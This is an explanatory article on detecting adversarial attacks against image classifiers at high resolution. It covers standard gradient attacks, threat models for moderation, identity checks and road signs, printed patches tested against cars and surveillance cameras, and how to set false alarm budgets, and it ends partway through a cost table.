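# Detecting adversarial attacks on image classifiers in high-resolution, real-world images

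## Adversarial images, detectors and high resolution

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make an image classifier label it wrongly, while a person still sees the original content. The alteration is often too faint to notice. A detector is a second program that scores each incoming image and flags it if the score passes a threshold, so that a person or a fallback system can step in before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Researchers have built many detectors since the mid-2010s, but have tested most on pictures far smaller than an ordinary phone photograph.

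### How a small perturbation changes the label

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its answer. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually choose among 1,000 labels. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low probability. An attacker can use the same procedure to increase the loss, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image instead.

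Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the effect in deep networks. For every network and picture they tried, they found a barely visible perturbation (the difference between the altered image and the original) that made the network wrong. They got AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, to label a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Random noise of that strength does not have this effect. Even noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable left 51% of them correctly classified, while chosen perturbations about a sixteenth as strong left none. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker without access to the real classifier can develop perturbations on a substitute.

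Such small changes are enough partly because their effects add up over many colour values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a single weighted sum of the kind that networks compute in great numbers. If the image has n colour values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n. With weights averaging 0.01 and a change of about 1% per value (3/255), the sum grows by 0.36 for a 32×32-pixel image and by 17.7 for a 224×224 one. Random noise barely changes the sum, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel.

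### Attack budgets

If the perturbation had no limit, an attacker could swap in a different photograph. Researchers therefore set an attack budget, ε, and count an attack as successful only if it stays within that budget and makes the classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly.

The ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 3/255 lets each value change by at most 3. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 117 to 123, green from 61 to 67 and blue from 197 to 203. The attacker may change every other pixel by the same amount.

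The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. On a scale where full brightness is 1, moving all three colours of that one pixel by three steps gives a size of 0.02. Doing it at every pixel of a 224×224 picture gives 4.56. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 4.56 could instead drive twenty colour values in one spot from zero to full brightness and leave the rest unchanged, which the ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 would forbid. Neither measure tracks human vision closely. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and use them because earlier work did.

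Units vary from paper to paper. An ε of 8/255, 0.031 or plain 8 can all mean the same thing.

### The standard attacks

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack raise the loss as far as they can within a perturbation limit, ε, that the attacker picks beforehand. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. All five rely wholly or mostly on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases.

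FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The altered image is x + ε·sign(gradient), where x is the original.

PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, bringing the image back within the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points within the budget and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They argued from this that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients.

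*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which runs two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, a third gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and it brought accuracy below the published figure for all but two of more than 50 classifiers from papers proposing defences.

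DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the boundaries between labels as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. On two ImageNet classifiers, its perturbations were about 13 and 25 times smaller than those of FGSM when FGSM used the smallest ε that fooled the classifier on 90% of images.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty that stays positive until the classifier gives the label the attacker has chosen. It searches for the smallest weight that still produces that label. In one extreme case, it fooled an ImageNet classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each colour value, a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

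A detector's results depend heavily on which kind of attack it faces. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of classifiers built to resist attack, made AutoAttack the usual test, most often with perturbations of up to 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly every classifier without special training falls below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. But according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), even simple detectors flag AutoAttack at 8/255 almost perfectly, while other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to detect.

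All of these are standard attacks when the attacker targets only the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and tries to fool both it and the classifier.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, describes a very simple detector that scores an image by how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, relative to its overall brightness. Perturbations from FGSM and PGD look like fine grain spread over the whole picture, so they raise the score. Corbino proposes setting the threshold by scoring a held-out batch of ordinary images (calibration images) and taking the value that only a chosen share of them, say 1%, exceed. On one 227×227-pixel photograph of peppers, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, FGSM raised the score to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value and PGD to about twice.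 A test on one photograph cannot give an error rate, and a clean photograph of gravel might well score high too.

Error rates need counts. Suppose a tester runs some detector on 1,000 successful attacks and 1,000 ordinary images:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of successful attacks that raise an alarm, here 900 in 1,000 or 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of ordinary images that raise one, here 50 in 1,000 or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 900 out of 950, but this figure holds only when half of all incoming images are attacks. In most services the share of attacks in the traffic, called the base rate, is presumably tiny, so precision would be lower.

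Raising the threshold lowers both rates. At a higher threshold, the same detector might flag 700 attacks and 10 ordinary images. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

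AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a working service has to choose one. Suppose 1% of ordinary images score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack. The AUC is 0.99, but the detector flags no attacks at any threshold that keeps false alarms under 1%. Papers still rely on AUC. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it for its main comparison across datasets and attacks.

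### What counts as high resolution

Researchers have tested many attacks and detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. ImageNet photographs are larger and vary in size, but *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that networks work best at one fixed input size, and for ImageNet classifiers that size is usually 224×224. The widely used ResNet-50, for example, takes 224×224 inputs in *Multi-attacks* (2023), which are much smaller than the photographs a phone camera produces.

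| Picture | Width × height | Colour values | ℓ2 size if every value moves by 3/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64×64 | 12,288 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, as usually classified | 224×224 | 150,528 | 4.56 |
| 12-megapixel photograph | 4000×3000 | 36,000,000 | 71 |

The photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as the ImageNet input and nearly 12,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 picture. As the last column shows, a perturbation that changes every pixel by the same small amount has an ℓ2 norm of 0.65 on the CIFAR-10 picture and 71 on the photograph, so an ℓ2 budget means little without the image size.

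"High resolution" in this literature very often refers to the third row. *AdvFlow* (2020), which presents an attack, uses ImageNet as its example of high-resolution images. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) used ImageNet to test whether detection works on "higher-resolution images", and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) still uses the term for ImageNet pictures. Many tests use only smaller images. The largest in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), which compared eight detectors, came from Tiny-ImageNet.

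Results from small images may not carry over to large ones. A rate measured at 224×224 may not hold for a 12-megapixel upload, and it is not obvious whether it would be too high or too low. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties* suggests that larger inputs may be easier to attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* warns that CIFAR-10 results generalise poorly to larger images, and that gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution rises. Larger images could therefore make attacks both easier to carry out and easier to detect.

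### The detector network of 2017

In early 2017, the Carlini-Wagner attack had just broken defensive distillation, one of the most promising methods for making classifiers resistant to adversarial images, and Metzen and colleagues wrote that no effective countermeasure was known. They built a detector by attaching a small second network to one of the classifier's middle layers. It output the probability that an input was adversarial. To train it, they froze the classifier's weights, made one adversarial copy of every training image, and taught the detector to tell copies from originals.

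Metzen and colleagues had practical reasons to expect more from detecting adversarial images than from another attempt to classify them correctly. Detection requires only a yes-or-no decision, without identifying what the picture showed before the attack. A warning is also useful by itself where a fallback exists. For example, a face recognition system can refer the identity check to a human, and a partly autonomous machine can hand over control.

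Whether such faint changes could be detected was a separate question. They favoured the explanation of Tanay and Griffin, who had objected to the weighted-sum account because the ordinary signal in a larger image grows along with the perturbation's effect. On this view, natural images lie near a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and the boundaries between labels run close to that surface at a slight tilt. An attack pushes the image a short way off the surface toward a nearby boundary, and a detector could learn to recognise these pushes if their directions are regular enough.

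The experiments suggested that they do. On CIFAR-10, detector accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. On ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, it was at least 85% with one exception. The exception was a multi-step ℓ2 attack at its smallest budget, roughly one step of 255 per colour value, where the detector did no better than chance. A detector trained on a larger budget of the same attack reached 78% on these faint perturbations, so they were detectable, but the first detector had not learned to detect them. In general, detectors trained on faint perturbations also worked on stronger ones of the same kind, while detectors trained on strong perturbations worked much less well on fainter ones.

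These accuracies come from test sets that were half ordinary and half attacked pictures. An accuracy of 90% on such a set could mean a false alarm rate anywhere from zero to 20%, and with only 500 ordinary ImageNet pictures in the test, a single false alarm adds 0.2 percentage points to that rate. The results established that standard attacks leave a learnable trace in pictures of up to 224×224 pixels, but they give little evidence of whether the detector's false alarm rate is low enough for practical use.

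Detection proved harder than early work had suggested. Metzen and colleagues themselves found that an attacker who also used the detector's gradient could reduce its accuracy to close to chance on CIFAR-10, though retraining against such attackers brought it back above 70%. Attackers who knew about other early detectors soon defeated them too, and later theoretical work showed that detection is not in principle much easier than correct classification.

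## Deciding which attacks the detector must catch

No detector catches every attack on a classifier, so its builders have to decide early which attacks it must catch. Security engineers record this decision in a threat model, a short description of the attacker they want to stop. For an image classifier, the threat model should state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker can alter and by how much.

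### Writing the threat model

An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Someone uploading a banned picture only needs the classifier to rate it acceptable, while an impostor at an identity check must match one specific customer, which is usually harder.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker who can only submit images and read the outputs has to search by trial and error, often with many queries. An attacker with no access has to build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Any of these attacks may also be adaptive, meaning that it is designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

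An attacker who alters an image file can set every colour value in it, but changes to a physical object, such as a sign or a jacket, reach the classifier through a camera and are affected by distance, angle and light. The usual ε budgets limit how much pixel values can change, so they suit attacks on files but are a poor fit for attacks on objects.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete example in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Their attacker has the classifier's weights, starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly, and tries to make it assign any other label. The change must stay within an ℓ2 budget that the defender chooses and announces as the level of protection. The researchers claim nothing about larger changes. The defender cannot retrain the classifier and can only accept each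 image or refuse it and pass it to a fallback. The researchers apply this description to content moderation, biometric access control and driving.

It doesn't fit all three equally well. Their example for driving is a sticker on a stop sign, but one of their main ImageNet results uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. If full brightness counts as 1, changing a single colour value by about 25 steps out of 255 uses up that budget. A sticker changes thousands of values by more than that, so a detector could keep its promise in full and still miss every sticker. It is safer to write a separate threat model for each service. A first draft might look like this:

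| | Content moderation | Identity check | Road-sign recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A banned picture passes as acceptable | A face matches a chosen person, or nobody | A car misses a sign, or sees one that isn't there |
| Knowledge | Answers to earlier uploads | A few answers, or none | Usually none, so a substitute model |
| What the attacker alters | An image file | An uploaded photo, or a face in front of a camera | The sign, or something near it |
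| How much | Anything, as long as viewers still see the content | Very little if staff also look | Anything that passes for dirt, stickers or graffiti |

### Three services

Most attackers in content moderation want an audience; they include spammers and sellers of banned goods. If the detector misses an attack, users may see a forbidden picture until someone reports it. A single miss does limited harm, but attackers reuse what works. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied disguised pornographic adverts on two Chinese social networks and found one image that 251 accounts had posted 4,171 times. When the detector flags a picture, the platform can hold it back and send it to a human reviewer, who will usually see at once what it shows.

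The people who attack an identity check are impostors who want to get into someone else's account or building, and sometimes people on a watchlist who want to avoid a match. One missed attack may be enough for an impostor to empty an account. But Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for a second proof of identity, which is a good fallback because someone already going through a check will probably put up with one more step.

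It is harder to say who would attack road signs, because there is no obvious way to profit from it. That leaves vandals, saboteurs and occasionally researchers. But a car that misses a stop sign can kill someone. The fallback is also weaker here than in the other cases, because nobody can review a camera frame within the tens of milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues allow for driving. They propose a safe stop and argue that a self-driving system can tolerate some unnecessary stops. That seems optimistic, since an unexpected stop in moving traffic is also dangerous. A driver-assistance system can at least leave the decision to the driver.

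### Counting only successful attacks

The detection rate covers only successful attacks, so a tester should leave out altered images that did not fool the classifier and images that the classifier got wrong before they were altered.

Suppose a tester runs an attack on 1,000 photographs, of which the classifier had already mislabelled 200. Of the other 800, the attack changes the label of 500 and fails on 300. Two detectors might then do as follows:

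| Images flagged | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Of the 500 successful attacks | 450 (90%) | 300 (60%) |
| Of the 300 failed attacks | 30 (10%) | 270 (90%) |
| Of all 800 together | 480 (60%) | 570 (71%) |

Detector A is much better at catching attacks that fool the classifier, but its pooled figure is worse. This could easily happen in practice. On a plain picture, such as a red sign against a blue sky, added grain is easy to spot and the classifier may be hard to fool. A detector that responds to grain would then do best on the images where the attack fails.

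The 200 images that the classifier had already mislabelled also distort the result, because an attacker could "succeed" on them without changing anything, and the detector would have nothing to find.

Once the classifier is in service, flagging a harmless perturbation also delays a correct decision without preventing an error. No detector could flag every harmless perturbation without flagging ordinary images too, because brightening one pixel by one step gives another ordinary photograph. Zhang and colleagues therefore set out to refuse only altered images that change the classifier's answer from right to wrong. Failed attempts may still be worth logging, since they can show that someone is probing the service, but they belong in a separate count.

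A wrong label is not always enough for an attack to succeed. A spammer can get a picture past the filter by blurring it until viewers can't tell what it shows, but the picture is then useless as an advert. A car may misread a sign in one frame and read it correctly in the next, so the error may not affect how it drives. The threat model should therefore define success by what the whole system does.

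### What attackers have done so far

The most detailed evidence comes from content moderation, where the attacks look very different from the standard ones. Yuan and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo in 2018. They built a tool, Malèna, to find pornographic adverts that had got past at least one of four explicit-image filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. It flagged 4,353 images, or about one in 930, and 35.6% of these had passed all four filters.

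The advertisers' methods were crude, and many images combined several:

| Method | Share of the 4,353 images |
| --- | --- |
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency | 1.0% |

The count is uncertain. On a hand-labelled test set, Malèna flagged 21 of the 250 images it should have passed over. At that rate it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms over the whole collection, far more than the 4,353 images it reported, so the test images were probably not typical of the collection. The mix of methods is probably more reliable than the count.

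These changes are far outside the usual budgets. When Yuan and colleagues imitated the advertisers' methods on 250 explicit pictures, their mildest noise had a standard deviation of about 73 steps out of 255, assuming they measured brightness from 0 to 1. Noise this strong made Google's and Yahoo's filters much less effective, although faint random noise does little to a classifier. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees also worked well, but rotating it by 90 or 180 made little difference. The filters seemed to rely on skin colour, since they caught red-tinted pictures most easily and green-tinted ones least.

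They also searched for pictures with almost invisible perturbations that got past all four filters, and found none. To check that Malèna could detect such pictures, they made 200 with the Carlini-Wagner attack against Yahoo's filter. The filter missed all 200 and Malèna caught 196. This is fairly convincing evidence that the advertisers on those two networks weren't computing gradients in 2018. They didn't need to, because their customers didn't mind a grainy or tilted picture.

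Research on phishing supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. In slides on the work, Apruzzese (2023) reports that the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. This is weak evidence because a successful invisible attack would probably go unreported. The team also obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, which could not classify about 9,000 samples with confidence in July 2022. Two of the researchers later described 11 evasion tactics that phishers use, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023).

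More recent work mostly tests what attackers could do, rather than observing what they do. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) audits the image-moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google without access to their internals, and reports that simple transformations still break them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that carefully optimised perturbations can get explicit pictures past two commercial filters and make widely used AI models mistake one public figure for another. Attackers can therefore succeed with subtle changes, but they have little reason to make the extra effort while simple transformations such as rotation and noise are enough.

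For a moderation service, this means testing against rotation, blur, noise and stickers before spending much effort on 8/255 perturbations. These crude attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary uploads, because users often tilt, blur and tint their photographs, so signs of alteration are weak evidence of an attack. Subtle perturbations still belong in the threat model, because attackers may turn to them once the crude methods stop working.

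### Why printed patches need their own threat model

A printed patch is a pattern that an attacker sticks on an object or carries in front of a camera. *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (Tangermann, 2019) describes a patch from engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium that a person could hang around their neck to hide from software that finds people in surveillance footage. The literature calls such software an object detector, but it looks for people and cars, not attacks.

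Attack budgets are designed for attackers who change many pixels by amounts too small to notice, so they don't fit patches, which change a few pixels by any amount. A 50×50-pixel patch covers 5% of a 224×224 picture. If it shifts every colour value it covers by half the full range, its ℓ∞ size is about 128/255, sixteen times the common budget of 8/255. Its ℓ2 size is 43, compared with 4.56 for a change of 3/255 to every value in the picture. People can see the patch but may take it for decoration.

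The pattern also has to work when photographed. *DarkCogswell* (2026), an account of one clothing project on the amateur radio blog hamradio.my, notes that fabric folds as the wearer walks and that fine detail disappears at 50 metres from the camera. Designers therefore prefer large, repeating shapes. A detector that learned to recognise faint pixel-level grain may not respond to them.

### Finding a patch in a large frame

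Being confined to one place makes a patch easier to find than a faint perturbation. A detector can cover part of the frame with a plain square, rerun the classifier, and repeat with the square in other positions. If the classification changes when the square covers a particular area, that area was determining the classification, and the detector marks it as suspicious.

The square's positions must overlap enough that at least one of them fully covers the patch. A 64-pixel square that moves 33 pixels at a time does this for any patch up to 32 pixels wide. This takes 36 runs of the classifier on a 224×224 picture and 10,890 on a 4000×3000 photograph, which is far too many for most services. Shrinking the photograph to 224×224 first avoids nearly all of those runs, but a 32-pixel patch then becomes less than two pixels wide. If the classifier also works on the shrunken picture, the patch has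 probably lost its effect. Detection is harder when a system crops signs or faces from the full-size frame, because a small patch can still fill much of what the classifier receives.

A large frame therefore needs a faster first pass. The detector might look for patches of unusual texture, or search only around the objects that matter to the service. Malèna, which Yuan and colleagues built to find disguised pornography, takes the second approach. It keeps only images that contain text or a QR code, since an advert needs contact details, then outlines each person and classifies each of those regions separately. This reduces the influence of a sticker or a burst of noise elsewhere in the image. The whole process took 2.3 seconds per image on one graphics card, which may be fast enough for a moderation queue but is too slow for a car.

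Covering parts of the frame can cause false alarms. If the photograph shows a small bird, covering the bird also changes the classifier's answer. The method also fails when the pattern covers the whole object, as with a poster over an entire sign, because hiding the pattern hides the object too. Some patch detection methods offer mathematical guarantees. Zhang and colleagues say that CrossCert, a 2024 system, can prove that some of the images it flags are attacks, though it may miss other attacks.

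### Printed attacks on commercial cars

Early papers on physical attacks often claimed to have tested them in the real world. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed papers on attacks involving human subjects and found this testing minimal, poorly described and often an afterthought. For road signs, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system and said it worked consistently in real driving conditions.

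The results of a broader test were much less alarming. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, generated each on two substitute models, and stuck the printed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, so there were five pairings of car and sign, which made 30 combinations across the three attacks and two substitute models. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine.

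Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both on the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when those attacks were built on one research model and tested on another.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

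If a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, an attack that hides the sign must work every time. One that works 90% of the time at each chance therefore succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign has to fool the car only once, so even a 10% success rate at each chance gives an overall probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real camera frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. When Wang and colleagues took the car's memory into account, the apparent success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

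Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The attacks may have transferred poorly from the substitute models.

Attacks could also succeed more often than the test's headline figure suggests. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 5 seconds at 25 mph. The slower approach makes it harder to hide the sign because the car has many more chances to recognise it. The road test did not include attacks that make false signs appear, which memory should help.

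### The noRecognition project

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, presented patterns meant to hide people and vehicles from surveillance software. His project, noRecognition, uses a model that paints a pattern, then repeatedly tests it against recognition software and adjusts it. According to TechSpot, he ran about 31 million tests from his home and produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried. Fast Company Middle East describes these as digital tests and says that he used AI throughout. Optimised attacks no longer require a research laboratory, so it is less safe to assume that real attackers will stick to simple tricks.

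The patterns did not always work, even in simulation. According to hamradio.my, clothing with the patterns hid the wearer in 148 of 240 simulated trials (61.7%) against a model taken from a commercial camera's software.

The road test went less well. Working with the video channel Donut Media, Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a number-plate camera made by Flock Safety. TechSpot quotes him as saying that the test proved the pattern effective. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera detected the unwrapped car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence, and Swearingen said that it saves no photograph below 75%. The camera still detected the car with the bodywork wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the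 driver's view.

Carscoops explains that these cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat. RAND, the US research organisation, had recommended combining sensors in this way in a report on military uses. The report found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk in military settings than academic research implies, because they are hard to carry out and cheaper methods often work better. Drivers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that people avoiding these cameras have tried methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns.

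In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) describes the results as promising, with "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". Even the one success on the road is hard to interpret, because covering the windows added more of the pattern but also hid a feature that makes a car recognizable. In its simulations, the project accounted for this problem by testing a plain black garment of the same size and subtracting its effect, according to hamradio.my. The equivalent road test would have used a plain wrap over the same car and windows, but Carscoops mentions no such test.

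## Setting a false alarm budget

After choosing which attacks to catch, the operators of a service have to decide how many false alarms they can tolerate. This false alarm budget depends on how many images the service receives, how rare attacks are, and what happens after an alarm. A busy service usually needs a false alarm rate far below those reported in research papers.

### From error rates to precision

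Suppose a photo-sharing service receives ten million uploads a day, and one in 100,000 is a successful attack. That makes 100 attacks and 9,999,900 ordinary images. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 80 of the attacks and about 500,000 of the ordinary images, so only about one alarm in 6,250 is correct.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer as a formula. Let b be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. The share of uploads that are attacks and raise an alarm is bD, and the share that are ordinary and raise an alarm is (1 − b)F. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is therefore

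precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

In the example this is 0.000008 / (0.000008 + 0.05), or 0.016%. Better detectors do as follows on the same uploads:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 500,000 | 0.016% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 99.97% | 0.027% | 100 | 2,700 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

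Shen, Bi and colleagues report in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (2026) that their detector, Falcon, catches about 80% of attacks at a false alarm rate of about 5% on six commercial image services, including those of Google, Amazon and Baidu. The figures of 99.97% and 0.027% come from *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), which describes a detector for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. The detector raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures at 224×224 pixels. That is an excellent result against standard attacks, but on this service it would still give about 27 false alarms for every real one.

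The false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. If 100 out of 10 million images a day are attacked, raising the detection rate from 80% to 99% adds 19 true alarms a day, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% removes about 490,000 false ones. For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about equal to the fraction of images that are attacked times the detection rate, which is close to 0.001%.

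Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which few services know. If one upload in 1,000 were an attack, the detector with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms would give 9,900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones a day, so about half its alarms would be false. The count of disguised pornographic adverts on two Chinese networks came to about one image in 930, though that count was uncertain. The base rate can also jump when one advertiser starts a campaign. But the detector would give about 10,000 false alarms a day in all these cases, so it makes sense to set the budget as a daily number.

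### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among healthy people far outnumber the sick.

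Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that looks for intruders in computer logs. The example network produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms are real if the software detects every intrusion, and 58% are real if it detects 70% of them. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

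A security officer might have time to check 102 alarms, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing so. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device even if only half its alarms were false. Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security, so could only guess at the exact level people tolerate there. Attackers can exploit this loss of trust. Axelsson cited old advice to break into a building during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. On a photo service, an attacker might upload harmless pictures that set off the detector until reviewers stop looking carefully.

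Axelsson compared published intrusion detectors with the target of one false alarm per 100,000 events. A few came close, but several had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the target.

### A camera at 30 frames a second

A video camera can use up a false alarm budget even faster than a stream of uploads. At 30 frames a second it produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means about 108 false alarms an hour, which is far too many for a car that stops at each one.

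The errors on successive frames are not independent, however, because the scene barely changes in a thirtieth of a second. If a gravel road pushes the score over the threshold in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. The 108 false alarms might come as four bursts of 27 frames, each lasting about a second. A guard watching the camera would then have four interruptions an hour.

The same clustering makes it ineffective to wait for three alarms in a row. With errors in four long bursts, this rule would remove none of the four interruptions. If errors were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about once in a billion frames, or roughly once a year of continuous running.

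*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) provides some indirect evidence on whether errors are independent from frame to frame. NIST, the US standards agency, tested software that detects people trying to fool a face-recognition camera with photographs or masks, using 617 videos and single stills from the same sessions. With thresholds that let 1% of attacks through, one algorithm's false alarm rate fell from 19% on stills to 2% on videos, but another's stayed at 3%. A typical video had about 600 frames, so any algorithm that averaged over all of them would have had almost no false alarms if errors were independent, though some algorithms may have used only a few frames. A camera's operator should therefore count separate interruptions per hour on long recordings rather than estimate them from the rate per frame.

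### Putting a price on errors

Reviewers' time sets one limit on false alarms. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each image and works seven hours a day, they can check 840 images a day. The photo service would need about 12 reviewers to handle 10,000 false alarms a day and nearly 600 to handle 500,000. Three reviewers could check 2,520 images a day. About 100 of those would be real attacks, leaving time for about 2,420 false alarms, a rate of 0.024%. Ngan and colleagues similarly recommend limiting false alarms to the number that secondary-check staff can handle in places with many honest users, such as automatic passport gates.

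Staffing only shows what the service can manage, though, and the detector also has to be worth its cost. Suppose each missed attack costs $100 in complaints, clean-up and lost advertising. A detector that catches 99 attacks a day then saves up to $9,900, and its false alarms should cost less than that. How many it can afford depends on what each alarm triggers:

| What an alarm triggers | Cost per false alarm | False alarms a day at break-even | False alarm rate |
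| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing the upload | $5 | 1,980 | 0.02% |
| Human review | $0.20 | 49,500 | 0.5% |
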